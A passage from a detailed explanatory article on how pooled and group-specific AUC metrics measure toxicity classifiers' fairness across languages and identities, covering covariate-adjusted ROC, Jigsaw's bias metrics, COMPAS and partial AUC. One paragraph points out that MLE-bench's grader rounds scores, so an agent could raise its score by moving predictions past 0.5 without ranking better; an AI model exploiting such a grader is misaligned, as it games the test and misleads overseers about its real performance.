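Balancing prevalence across languages in a test set therefore guards against this kind of inflation but not against deflation. Tsue and colleagues recommend balancing as a precaution for medical trials because they consider an underestimate safer than an overestimate. Balancing doesn't help with dilution, because a small language with the same prevalence as the others still supplies very few of the pairs.

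Radiologists have known about deflation for decades. When the readers of scans use the rating scale differently, pooling their ratings lowers the ROC curve even if each reader separates healthy from diseased patients equally well.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

To correct for inflation and deflation of the pooled AUC, Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, propose comparing each positive case only with negative cases that have the same value of a covariate, such as age, hospital or, for comments, language.

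One of their examples is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a substance in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels even without cancer. Some of PSA's apparent predictive power in a pooled ROC curve therefore comes from age. A doctor with a 70-year-old patient already knows the patient's age and wants to know how well PSA separates 70-year-olds with cancer from those without it.

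To draw the adjusted curve for comments, choose a false positive rate t and give each language its own threshold, so that t of its harmless comments are flagged. Then plot the overall recall that these thresholds achieve, and repeat for every t. In symbols,

AROC(t) = Σ p(g) × ROC(g, t)

where ROC(g, t) is the recall in group g at false positive rate t, and p(g) is again the group's share of the harmful items. The area under the curve is the same weighted average of the within-group AUCs, Σ p(g) × A(g, g). The cross-group terms have gone.

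An equivalent method for continuous scores is to replace each score with its percentile among the harmless comments in the same language, then draw an ordinary pooled curve from the percentiles. For a Bangla comment, 0.95 would mean "higher than 95 percent of harmless Bangla comments". An analyst can also use existing software, such as the R package described in *ROCnReg* (2020), which offers pooled, group-specific and adjusted curves.

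Applied to the earlier examples, the adjustment gives:

| Example | Within-group AUCs | Pooled AUC | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking in a 5% language | 0.50 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| Bell curves, 10% language | 0.70 and 0.97 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Score detects only the language | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Perfect rankings, shifted scores | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Original mammography model | 0.838 and 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.884 |

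The adjustment completely corrects inflation and deflation, since an average of within-group AUCs can't lie outside their range. It does little about dilution. A language with 5 percent of the harmful comments now gets 5 percent of the weight instead of 0.25 percent, but the average can still be 0.975 when the classifier ranks that language's comments no better than chance.

The groups' AUCs can also be weighted in other ways. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, extend the idea to models that predict when patients will fall ill. Their main version counts all matched pairs equally, which gives large groups even more weight. For the 5 percent language this would give 0.999, no better than the pooled AUC. The slides *The Personalized and Population AUCs* define a version for clustered data that averages the clusters' AUCs, so a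 small cluster counts as much as a large one. With the two languages as clusters, this gives 0.75. When the groups differ, none of these averages can replace reporting each group's AUC separately. Janes and Pepe say that group-specific curves are of interest in that case, and recommend the adjusted curve as a summary, especially for studies too small to estimate each group's curve precisely.

The adjusted curve also assumes that the operator can set a separate threshold for each group. This is feasible for languages, which software can usually detect, but much harder for dialects or an author's ethnicity. The pooled curve describes performance when the same threshold applies to everyone. In the example of perfect rankings with shifted scores, the adjusted AUC of 1 is right for a site that sets two thresholds. The lower pooled AUC is a better guide for a site with a single threshold, which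 can't catch more than half of the harmful comments without flagging harmless ones.

### Five conditions

A reader who sees a pooled AUC of 0.95 might conclude that the classifier works well for every group. That conclusion needs more than a high number. It is safe if five conditions hold:

- Equal separation within groups. The classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones equally well inside each group.
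- Comparable scores across groups. A harmful item outranks another group's harmless items as reliably as it outranks those of its own group.
- Equal error rates at the threshold in use. The operator's threshold flags the same share of harmless items, and the same share of harmful items, in every group.
- Equally valid labels. The labels in the test data are as accurate for one group as for another.
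- Test data that match live traffic. Within each group, the harmful and harmless test items resemble the ones that the classifier scores in use.

The dilution examples violate equal separation, while the mammography model and the shifted languages violate comparability. The statisticians Pardo-Fernández, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Van Keilegom make a similar distinction between covariates that affect a test's results without changing its ability to discriminate and covariates that change that ability. Error rates at the threshold need a separate condition because AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

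The last two conditions concern the test data, and no calculation on the scores can establish them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe a similar problem in medicine, where researchers often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick patients are labelled healthy. A model trained on these labels can underestimate the group's risk, and a test set with the same labels would count some of the model's correct warnings as mistakes. A platform that treats unreported posts as harmless would face the same problem if speakers of one language reported abuse less often.

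The match with live traffic matters because AUC depends on how varied the items are. Baddeley and colleagues give an example from gold prospecting in Western Australia, where deposits lie close to geological faults. Ranking locations by their distance to the nearest fault gives an AUC of 0.89 over the whole survey region. The AUC falls to 0.79 among locations within 20 km of a fault and to 0.66 within 5 km, because these smaller areas exclude the remote, obviously barren places.

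White and Rapsomaniki found something similar in 82 studies of heart disease and stroke, with 349,137 participants. Prediction models tended to look better in studies with a wider range of ages, but this association disappeared when they compared only people of similar age. A low AUC for a dialect may therefore mean that the classifier handles the dialect badly, or that the test items in that dialect were harder to tell apart.

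### When the pooled figure is true of every group

Equal separation and comparable scores are together enough to make the pooled AUC equal the AUC within each group. Read them as saying that all the within-group and cross-group AUCs have the same value A. The decomposition then becomes

AUC = Σ p(a) × q(b) × A = A × Σ p(a) × Σ q(b) = A × 1 × 1 = A

The result no longer contains the shares, so it holds for any mix of groups. A language can have 1 percent of the comments or 60 percent, and its prevalence can be far above or below that of the others.

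Conversely, if the pooled AUC has the same value A under every mix, then all the within-group and cross-group AUCs equal A. When all the harmful items come from group a and all the harmless ones from group b, the pooled AUC is A(a, b), so A(a, b) must equal A. This holds for every choice of a and b, including a = b. The result is the same if every group must have at least a few items of each kind, because the shares of harmful items from outside a and harmless items from outside b can be made as small as one likes, and the pooled AUC changes continuously with the shares.

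An analyst can test the two conditions by resampling a test set with different proportions of each group, keeping the prevalence within each group fixed, and checking whether the pooled AUC changes. Tsue and colleagues did this with their original mammography model. Adding UK exams to a US test set raised the AUC sharply at first, but it declined once they made up more than about 30 percent of the total. If the AUC changes more than it would by chance, at least one of the conditions fails. If it stays the same across a single series of mixes, that is weaker evidence that both hold, because errors in different blocks can cancel out.

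The pooled AUC can be wrong for every group even when the within-group AUCs equal each other and the cross-group AUCs equal each other. Chang and colleagues measure fairness in ranking by the gap between the within-group AUCs and the gap between the cross-group AUCs, which would both be zero in this case. Suppose both groups have bell-curve scores centred on the same midpoint and a within-group AUC of 0.90, but group 2's scores are three times as spread out. Both cross-group AUCs are then 0.874, and with equal shares the pooled AUC is 0.887. The error is small, but it shows that the cross-group AUCs must match the within-group ones as well as each other.

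The simplest way to meet both conditions is for the scores of harmful items to follow one distribution in every group and the scores of harmless items to follow another. Every A(a, b) is then the same, because it depends only on those two distributions.

Identical distributions aren't necessary, however. Suppose each of two languages has four harmless comments, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and two harmful comments:

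| | Harmful scores | Harmless comments outranked | AUC against either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 3 of 4 and 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Language 2 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 2 of 4 and 4 of 4 | 0.75 |

All four AUCs are 0.75, so the pooled AUC is 0.75 under any mix, even though the harmful scores in the two languages have different distributions. At a threshold of 0.65, the classifier catches both harmful comments in language 1 but only one of the two in language 2. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work arguing that constraints on AUCs can't guarantee equal score distributions and that a stricter criterion is needed.

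## Metrics that report each group separately

A pooled AUC mixes several kinds of pairs, and the simplest remedy is to report some kinds separately. Most metrics that do this come from Jigsaw, whose early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In this section, a group is the set of comments that mention a particular identity, whoever wrote them. The one exception is an example from criminal justice, where the groups are Black and white defendants.

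### Pinned AUC

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, which came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance terms like this one and retrained the model. False positive rates then varied less between identity terms. But the mean AUC on the general test set went from 0.960 to 0.959, so a developer who looked only at that number would have had no reason to prefer the new model.

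A separate AUC for each group can miss the problem too. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores comments containing "short" much higher than those containing "tall" or "average", whether or not the comments are toxic. Its AUC is 0.93 within each of the three groups and 0.79 over all the comments. The lower overall figure suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which group is affected.

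Their solution was to mix a sample of the group's comments with an equally large sample of all comments, and to calculate the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC(g) = AUC(sample of group g + equally large sample of all comments)

This gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two, so the group with shifted scores has the lowest value. But "tall" and "average" also drop from 0.93, because the comparison sample contains "short" comments.

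Dixon and colleagues summarised a whole model by adding up the absolute differences between each group's pinned AUC and the pooled AUC. Retraining lowered this sum by about a third, from 6.37 to 4.07. But the groups that contribute most to the sum aren't always the ones with the problem. In the height example, "tall" and "average" contribute 0.05 each, while "short" contributes nothing because its pinned AUC happens to equal the pooled one.

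In 2019, Daniel Borkan and all five inventors of pinned AUC warned against using it on real data. The mixture contains four kinds of pairs, and if the group has the same prevalence as the comments overall, each kind makes up a quarter of the pairs. Pinned AUC is then the unweighted average of the pooled AUC, the within-group AUC and two cross-group AUCs. If the prevalences differ, these four AUCs get unequal weights.

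Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed this on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". The word "gay" appeared in 1,514 of them, half toxic and half not. They deleted a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 in an early version of Perspective's model, although the model had not changed.

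The sentence counts explain the rise. In this table the first three AUCs come from the same team's companion paper, and the fourth is an estimate:

| Harmful sentence | Harmless sentence | AUC | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | "gay" | 0.98 | 25% | 23% |
| "gay" | Any | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |
| Any | "gay" | 0.57 | 25% | 17% |
| Any | Any | about 0.95 | 25% | 26% |
| Pinned AUC | | | 0.875 | 0.909 |

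The model's real fault is in the third row, where it scores harmless "gay" sentences too high. Deleting harmless sentences reduces that row's weight. This is a problem because groups that attract a lot of abuse have a smaller share of harmless comments in real data, and a classifier is most likely to over-flag those groups.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

The companion paper reports the parts separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, call all comments outside group g the background, b, and define three AUCs:

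| Metric | Harmful items from | Harmless items from | Block of the pooled AUC | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | A(g, g) | Poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Group | A(b, g) | False positives in the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Group | Background | A(g, b) | False negatives in the group |

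BPSN and BNSP AUC are the two cross-group AUCs in the decomposition, with the background as the second group. The suite omits only the background's own AUC. Each metric covers a single block of the decomposition, so its value doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless comments the group has. For example, deleting half of the harmless "gay" sentences at random would leave all three metrics the same, apart from noise.

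The suite also has two average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare comments that have the same label. Write S⁺(g) and S⁺(b) for the scores of random harmful items from the group and the background, and S⁻(g) and S⁻(b) for those of random harmless ones. Then

positive AEG = ½ − P(S⁺(b) > S⁺(g))

negative AEG = ½ − P(S⁻(b) > S⁻(g))

The positive and negative AEGs both run from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative AEG of 0.5 means that every harmless comment in the group scores higher than every harmless comment in the background. The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves. As printed, that formula has the opposite sign, but the paper's results match the version here. The older equality gap is the difference in recall between group and background at one threshold, and the positive AEG averages it over many thresholds. A value of 0 means only that neither side tends to score higher; the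 two score distributions can still have very different shapes.

Borkan and colleagues tried the five metrics on seven simulated groups. The background had well-separated scores each time:

| Case | The group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
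| C | As B, with mostly harmful items | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E | Harmful and harmless mixed together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F | More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

B and D are ordinary score shifts, and the cross-group AUCs show their direction. B and C have the same values despite their different prevalences, and pinned AUC was abandoned to achieve this. In E the group's scores cluster in the middle, like those of the Bangla comments in the dilution example, so both cross-group AUCs stay at 0.99 even though the ranking within the group is worse.

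The AUCs are almost useless in cases A and F. In A, a comment from the group outscores a background comment with the same label 92 percent of the time, but harmless comments so rarely outscore harmful ones that no AUC falls below 0.99. The AEGs do detect this shift. The shift does no harm if the operator puts the threshold in the narrow gap between harmless and harmful scores. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more abuse will start flagging the group's harmless comments well before anyone else's.

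In F even the AEGs are close to zero, because the group's scores have the same averages as the background's and differ only in spread. A fairly low threshold would flag more of the group's harmless comments, and a fairly high one would miss more of its harmful ones. Borkan and colleagues say their metrics are not sensitive enough for users who care about such differences.

### Two versions of Perspective

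Borkan and colleagues then compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained using the Wikipedia remedy. On the 77,000 template sentences the results for some of the identity terms were as follows, with the older model's value first:

| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
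| gay | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| queer | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| black | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.32 |

Among sentences containing "homosexual", the older model almost always ranked toxic ones above harmless ones. But it scored a harmless sentence containing the word above a toxic sentence without it 57 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Pinned AUC for the same word and model was 0.85, which many readers would find acceptable.

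The newer model fixed most of the misordered pairs but did not remove the shift that caused them. Its negative AEG for "homosexual" is still 0.45, so harmless sentences with that word outscore 95 percent of other harmless sentences. For "queer" and "black", the negative AEG got worse while the AUCs hardly changed. These two terms resemble case A.

Real comments are subtler than template sentences and harder to classify, so the team assembled 1.8 million comments from online forums, which crowd workers labeled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, the workers also recorded which identities the comment referred to. This method finds comments that a keyword search would miss, such as ones about "same-sex marriage".

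Toxic comments made up 8 percent of the dataset, but 14 percent of the comments that mentioned women, 21 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 28 percent of those that mentioned homosexuality. Pinned AUC would be misleading on data like these. Pooled AUC would be misleading too, because only about 7,900 harmless comments have the homosexuality label, just under 0.5 percent of all harmless comments. A model could score every one of them above every toxic comment and lose less than 0.005 of pooled AUC.

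Both models did worse on the real comments than on the templates, and the same identities tended to score poorly. The bias was usually towards over-flagging, especially for comments that mentioned Black, gay or Jewish people. On comments under 100 characters, the newer model did better than the older one for most identities. The exceptions included "black" and "asian", for which Jigsaw had added no extra harmless training text.

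Across comments of all lengths, the two models barely differed. Borkan and colleagues suggest that the remedy may not have carried over to longer comments, which is plausible because most of the text Jigsaw had added was short. The older model was also less biased on long comments, so there was less bias to correct.

On the templates, the older model's subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, so the only problem seemed to be that its scores for the group were too high. But on short real comments about homosexuality, the scores of harmless and toxic comments overlapped almost completely, so lowering every score in the group wouldn't have separated them.

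### Near-equal AUCs for Black and white defendants

Kallus and Zhou found one of the clearest examples of unequal cross-group AUCs outside content moderation in COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. After the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, its maker replied, among other things, that the tool's AUC was similar for Black and white defendants.

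Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on data about 6,167 people from the COMPAS dispute. They treated not reoffending within two years as the positive outcome and violent reoffending as the negative one, so a high score is good for the defendant. The standard errors are in brackets:

| Did not reoffend | Reoffended violently | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 (0.011) |
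| White | White | 0.701 (0.018) |
| Black | White | 0.604 (0.023) |
| White | Black | 0.813 (0.018) |

Judging by the first two rows, the model is slightly better for Black defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who didn't reoffend as safer than a white one who reoffended violently only 60 percent of the time, against 81 percent with the races reversed. Kallus and Zhou also counted 15 white reoffenders whom the model ranked as safer than nearly every Black defendant who didn't reoffend. A second method, which learns the ranking directly, gave almost the same four AUCs, so the gap doesn't seem to be specific to logistic regression.

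A gap like this does not by itself show that the model is unfair. Its scores were well calibrated in both groups, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. If two groups reoffend at different rates, calibrated scores will usually be higher in one group than in the other, and this alone can make the cross-group AUCs unequal. Kallus and Zhou accept that calling the gap unfair also requires judging that innocent people from both groups should run similar risks of being misranked.

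They also tested how closing the gap would affect the pooled AUC. Transforming one group's scores, without changing the order within the group, brought the two cross-group AUCs to 0.724 and 0.716 and lowered the pooled AUC from 0.743 to 0.730.

The same question arises for comments, because toxicity is more common in comments about some identities than about others. A low BPSN AUC may partly reflect that difference, but a site can still decide that people who write harmless comments shouldn't be penalized because of it.

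### Combining the groups into one number

Three AUCs for each of nine identities make 27 numbers. Developers who need to rank models usually want a single number, which they can get in several ways.

The AUC gap is the highest within-group AUC minus the lowest. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommend it to teams that build maths software for schools, because it works with any number of groups, including overlapping ones. The gap is only 0.036 for the COMPAS model, because the metric leaves out the cross-group AUCs. Another option is to report only the worst group's AUC.

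Jigsaw used a power mean in a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests. The competition drew more than 3,000 teams, according to Jigsaw's slides, hosted by Data Council. For N groups with AUCs m₁ to m_N, the power mean with exponent −5 is

M = [(m₁⁻⁵ + … + m_N⁻⁵) / N]^(−1/5)

An exponent of 1 would give the ordinary mean, and an exponent approaching minus infinity would give the worst group's AUC. At −5, low AUCs count for more than high ones, but not overwhelmingly. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) prints the formula without the outer exponent, and nine AUCs of 0.9 would then give 1.69 instead of 0.9.

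The competition took the power mean of the subgroup AUCs over nine identities, then did the same for the BPSN and BNSP AUCs. The final score was the equally weighted average of these three means and the pooled AUC, though the general formula in *MAFIA* (2024) allows the four parts to have different weights.

Suppose that three models have the following within-group AUCs for nine identities:

| | Within-group AUCs | Ordinary mean | AUC gap | Worst group | Power mean |
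|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Eight at 0.95, one at 0.65 | 0.917 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.862 |
| Model 2 | Nine at 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| Model 3 | Four at 0.95, five at 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.849 |

Model 2 ranks best on AUC gap, even though Model 3 is at least as good for every group and much better for four of them. Models 2 and 3 have the same worst-group AUC. Model 1 ranks first on the power mean despite being poor for one group, and it would stay first until that group's AUC fell to about 0.63. If the group's AUC fell to 0.5, Model 1's power mean would drop to 0.734 and it would rank last, but it would still rank first on the ordinary mean.

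Even then, the penalty in the competition's final score would be modest. If the other three parts stayed at 0.95, a model no better than chance for one of nine identities would score 0.896 instead of 0.950. In practice the cross-group parts would probably fall too, but a team could offset some of the loss by improving elsewhere.

The flaw in the AUC gap also appears in real results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) prompts language models for the probability that a text is hateful and reports an AUC for each targeted group. Across six of these groups, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.56 for gemma-3-1b-it, a very small model, and from 0.62 to 0.77 for Qwen3-32B. The AUC gap is 0.08 for gemma-3-1b-it and 0.15 for Qwen3-32B, so the model that is close to guessing looks fairer. The gap also tends to grow when groups are small, because their AUCs are noisy.

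The worst group's result is the easiest of these numbers to interpret when choosing between models, as long as it is reported alongside the results for all the other groups and someone also checks the cross-group AUCs.

### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 use

Researchers still use pinned AUC. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) include the sum of pinned AUC differences among the metrics in their survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used pinned AUC to audit five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They mention its known limitations but consider it the most reliable threshold-free metric for comparing groups.

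Their use of it is defensible, because they balanced harmful and harmless items in every group, which makes the four weights equal. But balancing doesn't separate the four parts. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of subtle hate speech, Google's service had a pinned AUC of 0.49 for texts about Jewish people. That could mean poor ranking within the group, scores that are too high, or both. The audit's error rates are more informative. The service flagged 385 of 400 such texts, half of which were harmless.

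Borkan and colleagues' three AUCs have lasted better, often in the competition's format. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tests language models after quantization, which stores their weights less precisely so that they take fewer resources to run. It calculates all three AUCs on 4,141 Jigsaw comments and combines each across identities with a power mean. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) does the same for a hate-speech classifier. Both leave out the average equality gaps, so they could miss a shift like the one in case A. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a plain AUC for each target group, which can't detect a shift in that group's scores, however large.

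The competition itself has become a test for AI agents, as one of the tasks in OpenAI's MLE-bench. The grading code in mlebench uses the same nine identities, exponent and weights, but it first rounds every score to 0 or 1. With only two possible scores, AUC reduces to

½ × (1 + recall − false positive rate)

at a threshold of 0.5. The classifier from the example of 1,000 comments, whose AUC was 0.933, had a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent at that threshold, so this grader would give it 0.85. An agent can raise its score here by moving its predictions up or down past 0.5, without ranking a single pair of comments any better.

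## Why equal AUCs can still mean unequal error rates

A deployed classifier acts at one threshold, while AUC averages over all of them. A classifier can therefore have a perfect AUC in every language and still flag all the harmless comments in one of them. Suppose that all comments of each kind get the same score:

| | Harmless comments | Harmful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
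| Language 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Every harmful comment scores higher than every harmless one, regardless of language, so both within-group AUCs, both cross-group AUCs and the pooled AUC are 1. But at a threshold of 0.3, the classifier makes no mistakes in language 1 and flags every harmless comment in language 2.

Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 would work for both languages, but an operator who tests only in language 1 gets the same perfect results at 0.3 as at 0.6 and has no reason to avoid 0.3. Borkan and colleagues simulated this small score shift in case A, and researchers have found that Perspective's scores for German text are shifted too.

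A pooled false positive rate can also hide the problem. If language 2 supplies 1 percent of the harmless comments, the pooled rate at a threshold of 0.3 is only 1 percent.

### Curves with equal areas and different shapes

Error rates can also differ when there is no shift in the harmless scores. Suppose that harmless comments in both languages follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful comments average 1.81 in language 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In language 2 they average 2.87, with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some of the abuse is blatant and some is coded. All four AUCs are then 0.90, so the pooled AUC is 0.90 for any mix of the two languages. Any threshold also gives both languages the same false positive rate, but usually not the same recall:

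| False positive rate | Recall in language 1 | Recall in language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 30% | 61% |
| 5% | 57% | 73% |
| 22% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 97% | 92% |

At a 1 percent false positive rate, the classifier would catch twice as large a share of harmful comments in language 2 as in language 1. It exactly meets the conditions of equal separation and comparable scores, but not that of equal error rates.

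*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives a similar example about a bank that scores loan applicants. Creditworthy applicants from two groups are equally likely to outrank someone who would default. Yet with a cut-off of 0.85, the bank rejects 30 percent of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 60 percent in the other. These rejection rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.72, where the bank would lend to about a quarter of the people who would default.

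Equal areas guarantee only that two continuous ROC curves cross somewhere, because a curve that was higher throughout would have a larger area. In the two-language example, they cross at a false positive rate of 22 percent, which is far too high for most comment sections.

Vogel and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a model on the COMPAS data. They penalised differences in AUC until African-American defendants who didn't reoffend were about as likely as others to be ranked below reoffenders. The model still made slightly more mistakes about African-Americans in the top quarter of scores, where a court might put its cut-off. When they instead penalised differences at two chosen points on the curves, error rates became nearly equal throughout that range and AUC fell only slightly.

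### Partial AUC

Partial AUC covers only the part of the ROC curve that an operator might use. If the highest acceptable false positive rate is β, then

partial AUC(β) = (1/β) × ∫ recall(u) du, for u from 0 to β

where recall(u) is the recall at false positive rate u. The result is the average recall over the acceptable range. Some authors leave out the division by β, so the largest possible value is then β instead of 1. With β at 5 percent, the two languages above have partial AUCs of 0.41 and 0.65, although both have a full AUC of 0.90. Random guessing would get 0.025.

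A two-way partial AUC also sets a minimum recall and counts only the area above it. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that the ordinary partial AUC can rank two classifiers in the wrong order because it includes area where recall is too low to be useful.

Neither version reveals a score shift when calculated separately for each group. In the first example, both languages have a partial AUC of 1. Dividing every score by 100 changes neither partial nor full AUC, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes. Finding out how often a system wrongly flags people in a language requires counting the errors in that language at the operator's threshold.

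### Precision when harm is rare

Even equal error rates can leave moderators in two languages with very different queues. Suppose that a classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and that 0.1 percent of comments are harmful. Among a million comments:

- 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and it flags 9,990 of them.
- Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8 percent.

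Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful comments and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a language where 0.1 percent of comments are harmful, a moderator would read about 12 flagged comments for each harmful one. In a language where 1 percent are harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 48 percent. The AUC could easily look excellent in both languages, since straight lines from this point on the ROC plot to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) have an area of 0.945 beneath them. For half of the flagged comments to be harmful at 0.1 percent prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent, with the classifier still catching 90 percent of harmful comments.

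### The case for precision-recall curves, and the reply

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Researchers summarise it by the area under the curve or by average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each harmful item's place in the ranking.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can deceive readers when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because people misread specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). Even a specificity of 99 percent can then come with low precision. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that detects a rare heart condition, chooses models by average precision because that metric is sensitive to the top of the ranking, where a screening tool operates. The study also reports AUC, because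 average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalences.

Average precision depends on how common harmful comments are, which is a serious drawback for comparing languages. Random scores give an average precision of about 0.1 where 10 percent of comments are harmful, and about 0.001 where 0.1 percent are. A lower value for one language may therefore mean only that abuse is rarer there. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues that there are no grounds for calling AUC misleading, since measures of discrimination aren't supposed to reflect prevalence or how serious different mistakes are.

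McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and argue that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can harm groups with low prevalence. They start by writing the two areas in similar forms:

AUC = 1 − E[Q(T)]

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × E[Q(T) / F(T)]

Here T is the score of a random harmful item, Q(T) is the false positive rate at threshold T, F(T) is the share of all items that score above T, π is the prevalence, and E is the average over harmful items. F(T) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives more weight to false positives there.

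For example, take ten comments ranked from highest to lowest score, with the harmful ones in second, third and eighth place. The top two comments are in English, and the seventh and eighth are in Bangla. A developer can swap either pair to put a harmful comment above a harmless one:

| | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.667 | 0.514 |
| Swap the two English comments | 0.714 | 0.681 |
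| Swap the two Bangla comments | 0.714 | 0.532 |

Both swaps raise the AUC by the same amount, but the English swap raises average precision about nine times as much. If harm is rare in Bangla and the scores reflect that, most Bangla comments will rank low, where corrections raise average precision only slightly. McDermott and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where one group's scores are accurate probabilities and its prevalence approaches zero, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve almost certainly involves two items from the other group.

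They also simulated model selection with two equally large groups, one with a prevalence of 5 percent and the other 1 percent. At each step they made 15 random changes to the order of the scores and kept the best result. When they selected by AUC, both groups' AUCs rose. When they used the area under the precision-recall curve instead, the high-prevalence group improved and the other got worse.

Their evidence from real data is weaker. On four datasets, including COMPAS and hospital records, the bias grew as the gap in prevalence between groups widened, but results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

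McDermott and colleagues also found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim. They still recommend it when false positives are especially harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their argument against choosing a model by its pooled precision-recall area is compatible with reporting precision and recall for each language at the threshold in use. It also doesn't show that pooled AUC is a good measure of performance on a language that makes up little of the data.

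### One confidence threshold for many African languages

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tests what happens when a multilingual system uses the same threshold for every language. The study covers news topics in 16 African languages and the sentiment of tweets in 14, not harmful content. Its threshold also differs in purpose from a moderation filter's, because it determines when the system is confident enough to label a text without human help.

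They trained one cheap model for each task and set the threshold by a method called split conformal prediction. For news, it works as follows:

1. Take articles with known topics and record how far the model's probability for the correct topic falls short of 1.
2. Find the shortfall that about 90 percent of these articles don't exceed.
3. For a new article, list every topic whose probability falls short of 1 by no more than this amount.
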